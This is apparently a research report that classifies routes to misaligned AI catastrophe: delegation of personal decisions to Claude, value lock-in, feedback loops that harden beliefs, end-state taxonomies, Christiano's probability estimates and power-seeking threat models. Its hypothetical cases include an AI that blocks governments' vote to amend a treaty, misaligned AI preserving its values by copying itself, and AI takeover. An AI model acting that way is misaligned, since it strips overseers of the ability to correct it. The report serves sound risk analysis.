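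The best evidence about delegation comes from conversations in which users repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner. Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and instructions such as to wait three or four hours before replying. Users appeared to send the messages with little or no change, sometimes over 50 to 100 exchanges. Some later regretted sending Claude's drafts and said the messages hadn't sounded like them.

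These findings show that some people let AI make personal decisions for them, but they provide little evidence about whether institutions will stop needing people. Sharma and colleagues count someone as empowered if they see their situation accurately and act on their own values. By this definition, a person whom no employer or government needs could still be fully empowered. The study would also miss a company replacing all its accountants with AI, because that wouldn't involve the accountants discussing their personal lives with Claude.

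Sharma and colleagues suggest a link between the two. Before AI systems replace people outright, people working with AI may outcompete people working alone. If the AI shapes what these teams produce, economic and cultural work could increasingly reflect its values instead of theirs. The study doesn't measure how such teams perform, so this remains a hypothesis.

A separate analysis covered conversations that users gave feedback on between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe risks became more common over the year, especially after May 2025. The cause might be a change in the AI models, in how much people trusted them, or in which users chose to give feedback. Even if people really were delegating more decisions, that wouldn't show they were permanently disempowered, because they might still be able to take the decisions back.

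Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. A model trained to predict which answers people prefer, and meant to reward helpful, honest and harmless ones, sometimes scored the riskier answer higher too. This resembles the start of Christiano's story, in which a measure such as user approval diverges from what is good for the user. It might also mean that many people are happy to let someone else decide. The study didn't test whether users would abandon an assistant that handed decisions back to them, so it can't show whether a company that built one would lose out to competitors.

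## Permanent lock-in of misaligned values

Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a set of ruling values, that nobody can change any longer or that is extremely unlikely to change. It differs from handing decisions to AI systems, which people can often reverse. If the locked-in values are bad, people might have to live under them for as long as civilisation lasts, even if everyone is healthy and well fed.

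Suppose a hundred governments sign a treaty on the treatment of AI systems. They don't know whether such systems can suffer, so the treaty lets companies use them however they like until somebody finds out. No government trusts the others to keep the treaty, so together they train an AI to enforce it and give it police robots. But the AI learns to protect the rule as originally signed. Forty years later, scientists establish that billions of AI systems are suffering, and every government votes to change the rule. The AI treats the vote as a breach of the treaty and keeps protecting the companies' data centres. It leaves taxes, schools and everything else to the governments.

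This is lock-in without a takeover, because the AI controls only one subject and the governments gave it that control. A takeover can also happen without lock-in. AI systems might seize every army and parliament, but have goals that change each time they retrain themselves. After thirty years they might split into factions, one of which restores elections in return for human help. Millions of people could have died by then, but the range of possible long-term futures would be about as wide as before.

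Lock-in does its harm by stopping people from correcting a mistake, and the mistake can be small. A rule that made the world 1% worse for ten thousand years would do as much harm as losing everything of value for a century. Lock-in also needs different defences from a takeover by force. The governments might have escaped their treaty if the AI's mandate had expired and returned control of the robots to them, but an expiry date wouldn't stop an AI that seizes an army.

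### Keeping values fixed

Rulers have never had much control over the distant future, because they die, their successors want other things, and they can't build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove these limits. The philosopher William MacAskill summarises their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) by imagining a dominant world power that wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely. It trains an AGI to enforce the constitution, stores copies of the AGI in several places, and makes every military and police robot obey the constitution. It also restarts the original AGI to check that the working versions still have the same goals.

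It is easy to store a neural network's values exactly by saving its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A trillion weights fit on a two-terabyte disk at 16 bits each. Saved weights also preserve how the network judges cases, including ones nobody thought of, whereas readers can come to interpret a constitution's words differently. Giving a network the intended values is much harder, because it requires solving alignment. A misaligned AI can preserve its own values without solving alignment, simply by copying itself.

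Disks decay, so the AI also needs error correction. Suppose, with made-up figures, that each stored bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping in a year. A single copy of the network would then pick up about 16,000 errors a year. If the AI stores three copies, compares them every year and keeps the majority value of each bit, an error would survive about once in 20,000 years. With five copies, that becomes once in about six trillion years. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, but a fault in the program that compares them could corrupt all five at once.

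An AGI doesn't age, but it needs factories and power stations that can replace its hardware as it wears out, and software that lets new computers run an old network. It also has to keep learning, because a network frozen in 2040 would understand very little about 2140. Learning can change its goals, so the original network has to check the versions that keep learning. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. But someone would have to explain the internet to the ghosts, and that person could influence their verdict. An old AGI would likewise have to judge successors that knew much more than it did and might know how to win its approval. People face the same difficulty when they judge AI research.

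To enforce the values, the AGI would have to detect and stop any attempt to build military or police AI that wasn't loyal to them. It would need stronger forces than any opponent and a way to monitor every large data centre. Two countries could also bind themselves with an AI-enforced treaty, provided each could verify what the other's robots would do. MacAskill thinks future advances in reading an AI's goals from its weights would make such verification possible in principle.

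Engineers already store and repair data in roughly this way. Nobody has shown that an AI can keep learning for centuries without its goals drifting, or that one could police a whole planet, so the case for lock-in is weakest on those two points.

### What "irreversible" has to mean

In the simplest model of lock-in, an arrangement has the same chance h of being reversed every year. The chance that it lasts T years is then:

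P(lasts T years) = exp(−hT)

| Yearly chance of reversal | Lasts a century | Lasts a millennium | Lasts a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.005% | practically never |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | practically never |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in a billion | almost certain | almost certain | 99.9% |

A regime with a 1% yearly chance of reversal would seem permanent to many people who lived under it, but it would almost certainly be gone within a thousand years. To have even a 37% chance of lasting a million years, its yearly chance of reversal would have to be 10,000 times lower. "Irreversible" therefore means little without a stated period of time. A treaty with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of reversal is irreversible for everyone alive and their descendants for many thousands of years, although it will probably end one day.

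The risks from different causes of reversal add up. If an AI regime cuts the yearly chance of a revolt to one in a billion, but its own goals have a one-in-a-thousand chance of drifting each year, it will last about a thousand years on average, and further protection against revolt will make almost no difference. Lock-in on the largest scale would require the regime to deal with every cause.

We can't tell from history whether that is possible. Every past empire has fallen or changed beyond recognition, which suggests that a one-in-a-million yearly chance of reversal would be unprecedented. But that record is reassuring only to the extent that an AI regime would resemble those empires. Suppose someone is 90% sure that AI regimes would have a 1% yearly chance of reversal, like a fairly stable regime of the past, and thinks there is a 10% chance that they would reduce it to one in a million.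 That person should put the chance of a regime lasting a millennium at about 10%, even though it would be only one in 22,000 at the 1% rate they think more likely.

The yearly chance may also change over time. MacAskill describes a world government that can secure its power for only ten years but uses that time to secure it for the next twenty, then the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

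Doubling the length of each period isn't enough to make the government permanent, though. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each one, it has a 35% chance of lasting through ten of them, or about 10,000 years, and a 12% chance of lasting through twenty, or about ten million, and its chances keep falling towards zero. If it also halves its risk of failure each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, it has about an 81% chance of never failing. A regime that learns from its early troubles could go from shaky to practically permanent, but only if it learns faster than new threats appear.

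### Models that learn from people who learn from models

Values could also become locked in without anyone enforcing them. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe a loop in which language models learn beliefs from people, repeat them back with added confidence, and then learn from the people they have influenced. They argue that this loop could leave a population stuck with false beliefs, or with harmful ones such as racism.

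In their mathematical model, many users and one AI all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user makes their own measurements, which contain errors, and tells the AI what they believe. The AI combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. The users treat the report as independent evidence, but part of it is their own opinion coming back to them, so they count the same evidence twice. The group almost surely ends up stuck away from the truth when:

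number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

A trust of 1 means giving someone else's belief as much weight as one's own. With 100 users and a trust of 0.2 in both directions, the left-hand side is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. Each trip round the loop multiplies the recycled confidence by four, and chance errors in the first few measurements soon outweigh everything people observe later. With a trust of 0.05 in both directions, the left-hand side is 0.25, so the recycled confidence fades and the group finds the truth.

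Qiu and colleagues call this condition relatively weak, since 100 users and a trust just above 0.1 are enough to meet it. They acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. This could make the condition much harder to meet. If an AI with 100 million users gave each of them a weight of one in 100 million, the condition would hold only if users trusted the AI more than themselves. Users in the model also never realize that the AI is repeating their own beliefs back to them.

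The researchers then simulated the loop with language models playing 100 people. The simulated people started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for young people. They repeatedly consulted an "authority" that seemed to be an expert but only summarised what the group believed. Across eight runs, the group converged on an extreme view on all four topics, at around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and they left the effect of new evidence to later work, so a group that is free to look things up might not get stuck.

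For evidence about real people, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned and measured the variety of those about morality, politics or religion. If the loop exists, variety should fall over time, and start to fall faster when a new version of the model, trained on newer human data, replaces the old one.

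Over the year, the variety of value-related concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes the researchers could study. For the last of the three, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant fall, and one showed a slight rise. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users, all six measures suggested that new versions reduced variety, but only two of those results were significant.

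Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occur. A new version might be better at certain tasks and attract more requests for them, without having learned anyone's opinions. The models are also several generations old. Even a real fall in variety wouldn't establish lock-in, because a year of data can't show whether people could change their minds later. The researchers suggest randomised experiments in which a browser extension alters what the chatbot tells some users.

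If the loop turns out to be strong, it would be a misaligned AI catastrophe that nobody intended, since neither developers nor users want a chatbot to harden people's existing opinions. It would probably be easier to reverse than the hundred governments' treaty, because no police robots would stop people from consulting other sources. But people who are confident of a false belief have little reason to check it.

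### Why the future might stop changing

Some people accept that values can persist for centuries but still expect the effects of any present event to fade eventually. MacAskill replies that the causes of constant change may end, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot.

One such cause is death. MacAskill suggests that if Stalin had been able to upload his mind, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of himself. This would be easier for a misaligned AI, since it is already software. Another cause is that children don't share all their parents' values. Whoever designs the next generation of minds, digital or biological, could choose what those minds want.

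A dictatorship whose citizens sincerely approved of it wouldn't need secret police, and the citizens wouldn't see themselves as suffering under its values. Even without a dictator, people might end moral progress by designing their descendants to share the moral views of the day. People could also fix their own beliefs. MacAskill imagines a zealot who makes himself permanently certain of his religion, or a community that expects its members to give themselves an unshakeable hatred of some political view.

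New technology has often shifted power away from those who held it, but this would stop if society ever discovered everything there was to discover. Conquest might also stop if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, because the groups that settled them first could keep them indefinitely. If star systems belonged to whoever reached them first, a brief lead during the first years of space travel would decide who owned nearly everything.

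MacAskill expects about a third of the variance in how good the future could be to disappear this century, mostly through causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. The figure is his personal judgement rather than a calculation. If he is right, misaligned AI accounts for less than half of the lock-in to worry about, and human rulers with obedient AI could account for a larger share.

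He also questions whether extinction is uniquely permanent. If people died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. By this reasoning, extinction has only about a one-in-four chance of leaving the region empty. A civilisation with locked-in values would still occupy the region and might keep newcomers out.

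Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Guive Assadi, 2026) lists decisions that could become permanent once AGI exists, such as setting up a world government, giving digital beings legal rights and dividing up the resources of space. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that people could change how some irreversible decisions are made by postponing them or bringing them forward. Their summary, Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, adds that people could influence whether lock-in happens at all.

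### Rivals, shocks and changes of mind

Rivals are the most obvious obstacle to lock-in. A country that froze its values and institutions might fall behind one that kept experimenting, and then lose a war to it. MacAskill answers that one country or alliance could gain a decisive lead during rapid AI progress, or that defence could become so easy that rivals stopped mattering. He admits that earlier periods of strong defence, such as the age of castles, ended when someone invented a better way to attack. His answer therefore relies on people eventually running out of such inventions. If several powers settled into a lasting balance, a misaligned AI that held one territory would lock in its values only there.

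Outside shocks have also ended many regimes. MacAskill expects advanced AI to predict and manage almost all environmental dangers, and copies in several places would protect against local disasters. But he also expects the years of fastest AI progress to bring enormous upheaval, including new weapons and highly persuasive ideologies. That upheaval makes early lock-in less likely to last, but it also gives rulers an excuse to attempt it, because widespread surveillance would help them prevent disasters as well as revolts.

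The people or AIs in charge could also change their minds. MacAskill allows that a world dictator might later give up power or reflect at length on what is worth wanting, though he thinks reflection is less likely when nobody can argue back. Some philosophers deny that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals, and if they are right, an AI might not care about preserving its own. But staying in power makes almost any goal easier to achieve, so most rulers have a reason to stay a little longer.

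A later ruler can also close the question after earlier rulers have kept it open, but nobody can reopen it once a ruler has successfully closed it. Even a small chance per decade that someone closes it would therefore add up over the centuries.

### Locking out improvement

Any set of values that people lock in today will contain mistakes they haven't noticed. This is a problem with locking in good values before anyone can lock in bad ones, though MacAskill acknowledges that it might seem reckless to leave open the possibility of a future fascist takeover.

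The US Constitution temporarily locked in protection for the slave trade. In 1787 its drafters barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and they also barred any amendment of that clause before the same date. Congress's ban took effect as soon as the clause expired. An AI enforcing the clause with no end date would still be protecting the slave trade today.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI. People can't list everything they value at any one time, so whoever specifies an AI's goals will leave out something that later generations find important. The paper's example, which uses illustrative dates, resembles the hundred governments' treaty. A system designed in 2026 might give too little weight to the interests of digital minds, and by 2050 it might be too entrenched to change.

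Keeping values open to change is also risky, because an AI or a propagandist could make them worse. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises but does not answer the question of how to distinguish healthy development of values from drift or manipulation. Without an answer, any safeguard strong enough to block manipulation might also block moral progress. For example, an AI trained by slaveholders would have treated support for abolition as a corruption of values.

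A more modest approach is to protect the means of correcting mistakes and leave the values open. Governments could put expiry dates on any power they give an AI and keep control of the machines that enforce its decisions. Making these rules permanent would also be a kind of lock-in, but people who later regretted them would lose much less than people who regretted a fixed moral code.

### A mechanism or a property

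Whether lock-in belongs in a list of mechanisms depends partly on its definition. Forethought reports that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it as an event that greatly reduces uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. *What is lock in* cites another definition, which counts a property of the world as locked in if it will very probably remain true for a very long time. Human extinction is a clear case under both definitions, as is a takeover that AI systems can sustain or a loss of influence that people can't undo. So lock-in is a property that the result of any mechanism may have. MacAskill adds that it comes in degrees.

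*what is lock in* also gives a narrower definition by Riedel, in which values are locked in if a single AGI makes the highest-level decisions for the whole world and its values never change. This definition is closer to a mechanism, since it describes an arrangement that keeps values in place. But it would exclude the hundred governments' treaty, because the AI there decides only one thing.

In the treaty case, the AI does the harm by blocking the vote. If it had let the vote stand, with everything else unchanged, the governments would have ended the suffering. None of the other five mechanisms describes this, because the AI kills nobody and seizes nothing, and its resistance doesn't depend on flawed advice or on people having become economically useless. Extinction is permanent because nobody is left to reverse it, not because an AI blocks the reversal.

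It therefore makes sense to treat permanence as a property of end states, and to count lock-in as a mechanism only when an AI keeps bad values in place by preventing people from changing them. This includes cases where an AI takes over and then entrenches its values.

This kind of lock-in can happen without misaligned AI. *Here Are The Pathways* lists several ways that AI could help establish a totalitarian regime, including better surveillance, AI systems with secret loyalties, and "successful alignment to bad values". If an AI enforced a dictator's values exactly as the dictator intended, that would be misuse, however long it lasted.

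## Mechanism, end state and severity

An AI could seize power, kill everyone and then keep its values fixed for good. That future would include takeover, extinction and lock-in, which lists of AI catastrophes often treat as alternatives. Takeover is something AI systems do, so it is a mechanism, while extinction is an end state for humanity. Lock-in can be either a mechanism or the permanence of an end state.

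Adding up the probabilities of the items in such a list counts some futures two or three times. The list also leaves out some catastrophes. If flawed AI advice caused a famine that killed 500 million people and the world then recovered, there would have been no takeover, extinction or lock-in.

People who seem to disagree about the danger may also be estimating different events. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, reportedly put the chance of doom from AI at about 12%, while a critic of his estimate put it at 60%. But Buterin gave at least a 9% chance of human extinction by 2050, and his critic 10%. They differ mainly about later extinctions and bad futures in which people survive.

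### Hazard, event and consequence

Chin uses three terms from risk analysis to separate the causes of AI harm from its effects. A hazard is a potential source of harm, an event is something that happens or changes, and a consequence is an outcome of the event that affects people's objectives. A tank of chlorine is a hazard, a leak is an event, and poisoned workers are a consequence. The table gives four of Chin's examples.

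| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss of control | An AI with superintelligent capabilities | It creates biological weapons and builds drones | Human extinction |
| Gradual loss of control | AIs with general capabilities | They displace human labour | Humans lose autonomy |
| Environmental risk | Data centres that use a lot of energy | Use of carbon-intensive energy rises | Environmental harm |
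| Geopolitical risk | Unstable relations between countries | Almost anything could set it off | Conflict and war |

The mechanism of harm is how an event, such as a takeover, leads to a consequence, such as extinction.

The terms fit sudden disasters best. Chin notes that no single event triggers the environmental harm, because it builds up continuously. The same seems true of AI displacing workers. He also accepts that the choice of which cause to call the hazard is partly subjective.

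Each row pairs one event with one consequence, but a sudden loss of control wouldn't necessarily end in extinction. The same superintelligent AI could use its drones to rule people instead of killing them, and the consequence would then be lost autonomy, as in the second row. Chin says each pathway is only one scenario among many, and he doesn't estimate how likely or severe any of them is.

### Classes of end state

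In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) first sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. He calls a risk endurable if the people affected could recover or cope, and terminal if it would kill them or permanently ruin their prospects. An existential risk is both global and terminal. A Nazi-style world regime that lasted ten years would be endurable for humanity as a whole but could be terminal for the peoples it persecuted.

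Bostrom then divides existential disasters into four classes. Three of them refer to "posthumanity", by which he means a society of people greatly enhanced by technology.

- Bang: a fairly sudden accident or deliberate act wipes out intelligent life that began on Earth.
- Crunch: human life continues, but humanity can never reach posthumanity.
- Shriek: humanity reaches a form of posthumanity that is only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
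- Whimper: a posthuman civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses almost everything we value.

These definitions combine the end state with how fast it arrives and, for bangs, with what causes it, so some disasters fit none of the categories. If AI-run factories starved humanity over two centuries, the extinction would be too slow for a bang, and it couldn't be a crunch because human life wouldn't continue. It also couldn't be a shriek or a whimper if no posthuman society had ever existed.

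Bostrom classifies a badly programmed superintelligence that annihilates humankind as a bang. If the same programming mistake led the superintelligence to spare people but confine them to one narrow way of life, the result would be a crunch or a shriek.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, classifies existential catastrophes by the kind of future humanity gets locked into: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world with civilisation in a terrible form (unrecoverable dystopia). Ord treats all three as permanent, which makes extinction a kind of lock-in, so a list that presents the two as separate categories has overlapping entries.

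He also divides dystopias by how many of the people living in them want them:

- Undesired: nobody wants it, but nobody can get out of it. Companies that have to automate to survive could create one together.
- Enforced: some people want it and impose it on the rest, perhaps with police robots.
- Desired: most people want it, for example because AI advisers have persuaded them that nothing better is possible.

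Sienicki and Sienicki, in their October 2026 preprint, distinguish human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, permanent disempowerment and recoverable disaster. They define the first two narrowly. Humanity is not yet extinct while survivors remain, even if they can no longer have children, and a collapse that lasts for centuries is still recoverable if people could eventually rebuild. The new civilisation wouldn't have to resemble today's, as long as it gave humanity a viable future.

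The three permanent outcomes can overlap, so multiplying the chances of avoiding each one can give the wrong chance of avoiding all three. Suppose that after some disaster, humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding extinction, an 80% chance of avoiding irreversible collapse and a 70% chance of keeping its influence. Multiplying these gives about 50%. But extinction would also end civilisation and human influence. If every collapse ended human influence too, keeping influence would mean avoiding all three outcomes, and the true chance would be 70%.

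### Six mechanisms and four end states

The grid gives an invented example of how each mechanism could lead to each of the four outcomes. Here, "permanent disempowerment" covers only futures in which people survive. Each example shows that a route is conceivable, however unlikely.

| Mechanism | Recoverable disaster | Irreversible collapse | Extinction | Permanent disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
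| Takeover by power-seeking AI | An attempt fails after killing millions | The fighting ruins both the AI and the land people need to rebuild | A pathogen that the AI uses to win power kills everyone | The AI governs and leaves people alive |
| Killing people as a precaution | The survivors of a pandemic disable the AI | The AI wrecks every attempt by survivors to rebuild industry | The AI hunts down the last survivors | The AI kills most people and guards the rest |
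| Destruction as a side effect | People shut the factories down after several failed harvests | Pollution leaves too little farmland to support cities again | Industry boils the oceans | People can live only in shelters that the AI runs |
| Flawed advice and research | A recommended crop fails in forty countries | A recommended scheme to cool the climate ruins farming for good | No clear route without another mechanism | Governments sign away powers they can't take back |
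| Gradual loss of human influence | Automated supply chains fail, and people relearn how to run them | The machines break down, and nobody can ever replace them | Automated companies outbid people for land and food | People hold every office but decide nothing |
| Lock-in of misaligned values | No clear route, because lock-in can't be undone | An AI enforces a permanent ban on industry | An AI enforces a ban on having children | An AI blocks every attempt to change the law |

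If people wrongly certified an AI as safe and it then killed everyone, the killing would belong in another row. It is hard to think of advice that would directly kill every human, because some people would ignore it or never hear it.

Nearly every mechanism could lead to several end states, and five of the six mechanisms could lead to extinction, so knowing either the mechanism or the end state isn't enough to identify the other.

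Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a claim of permanence needs more evidence than a claim of severe or prolonged damage. If cities were still in ruins a hundred years after a disaster, that alone wouldn't show that nobody could ever rebuild them. All the examples in the last three columns therefore need a reason why people couldn't recover. In several, the reason is that an AI would keep interfering, so these are also cases of disempowerment.

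Defences against a mechanism usually protect only one row of the grid, but stores of food and seed, and printed manuals for basic engineering, could help people recover after a disaster in almost any row. They would not help a well-fed population that had permanently lost its influence.

The grid's 24 cells leave out some bad futures. In the example of the hundred governments, an AI permanently blocks any improvement in the treatment of suffering AI systems, but people control everything else. Civilisation is intact and humanity hasn't lost its influence in general, so the case doesn't really belong in any of the four columns. Ord's desired dystopia is similar if people keep full control of the world and use it badly. Conversely, people who had lost all influence might live very well under a kind AI, which would be disempowerment without being much of a dystopia.

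### Measuring severity

End states also differ in severity, and the usual measures of severity can rank them differently. A pandemic that kills three billion people, after which the world recovers within two centuries, is far worse by number of deaths than a bloodless takeover after which everyone lives comfortably but nobody ever regains influence. If severity is measured by permanence, the takeover is far worse.

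How much value each catastrophe destroys depends on what people value. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today will probably fear the pandemic more. Someone who thinks most of what matters lies in the distant future may fear the takeover more, even if the two agree completely on what would happen in each case.

Even the number of deaths depends on how death is defined. Greenblatt's count for Redwood Research includes people whose brains are forcibly rewired beyond recognition. If an AI did this to everyone, humanity would be extinct by that count, even if every body were still alive.

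He also counts extinction only if an AI takeover causes it within 300 years, and excludes cases where well-informed people choose to let humanity end. Another forecaster with the same beliefs might reasonably set each of these criteria differently and get a different number.

### Christiano's figures

In 2023 Paul Christiano published separate probabilities for several bad outcomes because people kept asking him for a single one. He called them best guesses with half a significant figure of precision, and said he might answer the same question with 33%, 50% or 66% on different days.

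| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most people die because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future | 46% |

The last three figures cover the ten years after people build AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Christiano thought almost all of the takeover risk fell in the same period. The 22% consists of a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over and a 7% chance that smarter systems built by those AIs do so later.

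A mixed list made from these figures might include takeover at 22%, mass death at 20% and irreversible damage at 46%. These add up to 88%, but Christiano's estimate of the chance that at least one happens is about 46%, because he counts takeover and mass death as part of irreversible damage.

The part of the 46% that involves neither a takeover nor mass death is what remains after subtracting the 22% for takeovers and the figure for mass death from other causes. The 11% for mass death caused by a takeover is already included in the 22%.

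Neither takeover nor mass death ≥ 46% − 22% − 9% = 15%

The result is a minimum because takeovers and mass deaths from other causes might happen in the same future. For example, a war could kill most people, and AI systems could then take over what was left. If such futures accounted for 4 of the 9 points, the calculation would have subtracted those 4 points twice, and the true figure would be 19%. The calculation also assumes that every takeover and every mass death damages the future irreversibly. Any that didn't would not be part of the 46%, so subtracting them would also make the result too small.

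Christiano's own breakdown treats the groups as separate and assigns 15% to the remainder. His examples are people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. These wouldn't all be misaligned AI catastrophes, since people could do any of them with AI systems that worked as intended. But some could be, for example if a misaligned AI adviser talked a government into a commitment it couldn't reverse.

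The full breakdown is as follows, if the groups don't overlap:

| Future | Probability |
|---|---|
| Takeover, and most people die | 11% |
| Takeover, and most people survive | 11% |
| No takeover, but most people die | 9% |
| Neither, but the future is irreversibly damaged | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

Christiano puts the probability of irreversible damage at 46%. Asking him only about takeover would miss more than half of that probability, and asking only about mass death would miss 26 of the 46 percentage points.

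Even a careful breakdown can easily mix up two outcomes. Christiano labelled the 9% as a chance that most people die, but called the same 9% "additional extinction probability" when he added up the 46%. After a reader asked, he said he had assumed the two chances were very similar and had been imprecise. The difference could be large, since a war that killed 60% of people would leave more than three billion alive.

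Christiano and Greenblatt largely agree on how many people a takeover would kill, though their estimates can look further apart. By Christiano's figures, most people die in about half of takeovers, and he said that his expected death toll was close to his chance that most people die. Greenblatt gives about a 25% chance of extinction after a takeover, but also expects about half of all people to die.

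Christiano and Greenblatt define "takeover" differently. Christiano's definition covers any world that AI systems govern after people have failed to build AI systems that share human values or care a lot about helping people. That could include a slow loss of human influence without any seizure of power. Greenblatt excludes cases where AI systems gain power through deals with people and largely keep their side of those deals. If AI systems honestly bought up the world's land and companies and ended up governing everyone, Christiano might count it as a takeover, but Greenblatt wouldn't.

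### Decisive and accumulative paths

Other schemes sort catastrophes by how events unfold before the end state. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. On a decisive path, a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt disaster that leads to extinction or an unrecoverable decline. On an accumulative path, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until another shock causes an irreversible collapse.

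Her example of a decisive path is Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI gains computing power, which makes it better at gaining factories and energy, and nothing around it can slow it down. The damage comes from a single source that can reach every part of society.

Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario takes place in 2040. Convincing fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, household devices are full of security holes, and surveillance has worn down people's trust in their governments. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread, and because nobody trusts official information, governments can't restore order. Regional conflicts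 grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

Catastrophes labelled "decisive" and "accumulative" could reach the same end state. The labels also don't identify the mechanism. A misaligned AI could take over suddenly or after thirty years of quietly buying companies. Much of the harm in the 2040 scenario comes from criminals, propagandists and governments that use AI for their own purposes, which is misuse rather than misalignment.

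Some cases fit neither type. If people gradually lost their influence while remaining rich and at peace, there would be no abrupt disaster and no final shock followed by collapse. Chin defines gradual loss of control in nearly the same way as Kasirzadeh defines the accumulative path, with an event that finally triggers the catastrophe. But in his main example, AI displaces human labour and people lose their autonomy without any such event.

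A catastrophe can also seem sudden or gradual depending on which part of it is considered. Chin uses the Flash Crash of 2010 as a historical parallel for gradual loss of control. US stocks lost nearly a trillion dollars in value and then rebounded, all in less than half an hour, but the automated trading that made this possible had spread over several years.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without causing human extinction or a permanent loss. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, citing how a local outbreak of COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This connectedness is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but it doesn't show that a worldwide collapse would be permanent. Connections between countries could also speed up recovery if some places escaped serious damage.

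The distinction is most useful for deciding how to monitor AI risks. Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI for decisive risks, like that used for nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one area, such as finance or elections, and share what they find. An inspector who examined only the most powerful AI models could miss the 2040 catastrophe, because no single model causes it.

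### The case for mixed lists

A busy minister can remember takeover, extinction and lock-in, but not 24 combinations of mechanism and end state. Nobody has estimates for most of those combinations. A short list may bring the main worries to people's attention even if it mixes causes with outcomes. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord called extinction the most striking and graspable form of existential catastrophe.

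Naming the mechanism can also be enough when it makes one end state much more likely than the others. If people gradually lose their influence and never get it back, they are permanently disempowered almost by definition, so naming the end state as well would add little.

The shorthand works less well for takeover. Greenblatt estimates that about three in four takeovers would not lead to extinction. A government that assumed that takeover meant extinction might put all its effort into keeping people alive and none into preserving their ability to remove an AI from power.

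Mixed lists are also a poor basis for estimating probabilities. A useful estimate has to specify what the AI does, what happens to people and by when. Someone who gives a one-in-a-million chance that misaligned AI will kill every human by 2032 might think AI is harmless or progress will be slow. But they might also expect a takeover in 2031 that leaves a few thousand survivors.

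## Whether power-seeking should be the central category

This report has so far treated the six mechanisms equally. Many AI researchers would instead make power-seeking the central category, because they expect most misaligned AI catastrophes to involve an AI that tries to gain or keep control. A safety team that agreed with them would work mostly on catching AI systems that plot against people, and much less on checking whether honest-looking advice is right.

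### Schemes built around power-seeking

DeepMind's *Clarifying AI X-risk* (Zachary Kenton and colleagues, 2022) draws on a review of the best-known accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe. It distinguishes two technical causes. In specification gaming, developers reward the wrong behaviour during training. In goal misgeneralisation, the rewards are correct, but the AI competently pursues some other goal in new situations. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* illustrates goal misgeneralisation with an AI that learned to win a video game race in which it always passed a shiny coin. When the coin was somewhere else, the AI kept veering towards it and sometimes lost.

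Kenton and colleagues also distinguish two paths to disaster, misaligned power-seeking and the interaction of many AI systems. In the second, people depend on systems that affect each other in complicated ways, and can't easily stop or replace them. The DeepMind team expects any realistic catastrophe to involve several AIs, so the number of AIs doesn't distinguish the two paths.

Five of the accounts, including Carlsmith's report and the second half of *What failure looks like*, combined both technical causes and ended in power-seeking. The team's own consensus view did the same. But the team had deliberately reviewed popular writings in which the main problem was technical, so the count reflects what researchers had written about, not how likely each path is.

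The five accounts also aren't independent arguments. DeepMind's companion piece, *Threat Model Literature Review*, says that Carlsmith's account "encapsulates many other threat models", and counts this as a strength that might also be a weakness, because details matter. It lists the limited evidence of power-seeking in real systems as a weakness of Christiano's story. There is more evidence now, though the rates of power-seeking in routine tasks are low. Another summary of the same literature, *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk*, criticises how the DeepMind scheme handles technical causes.

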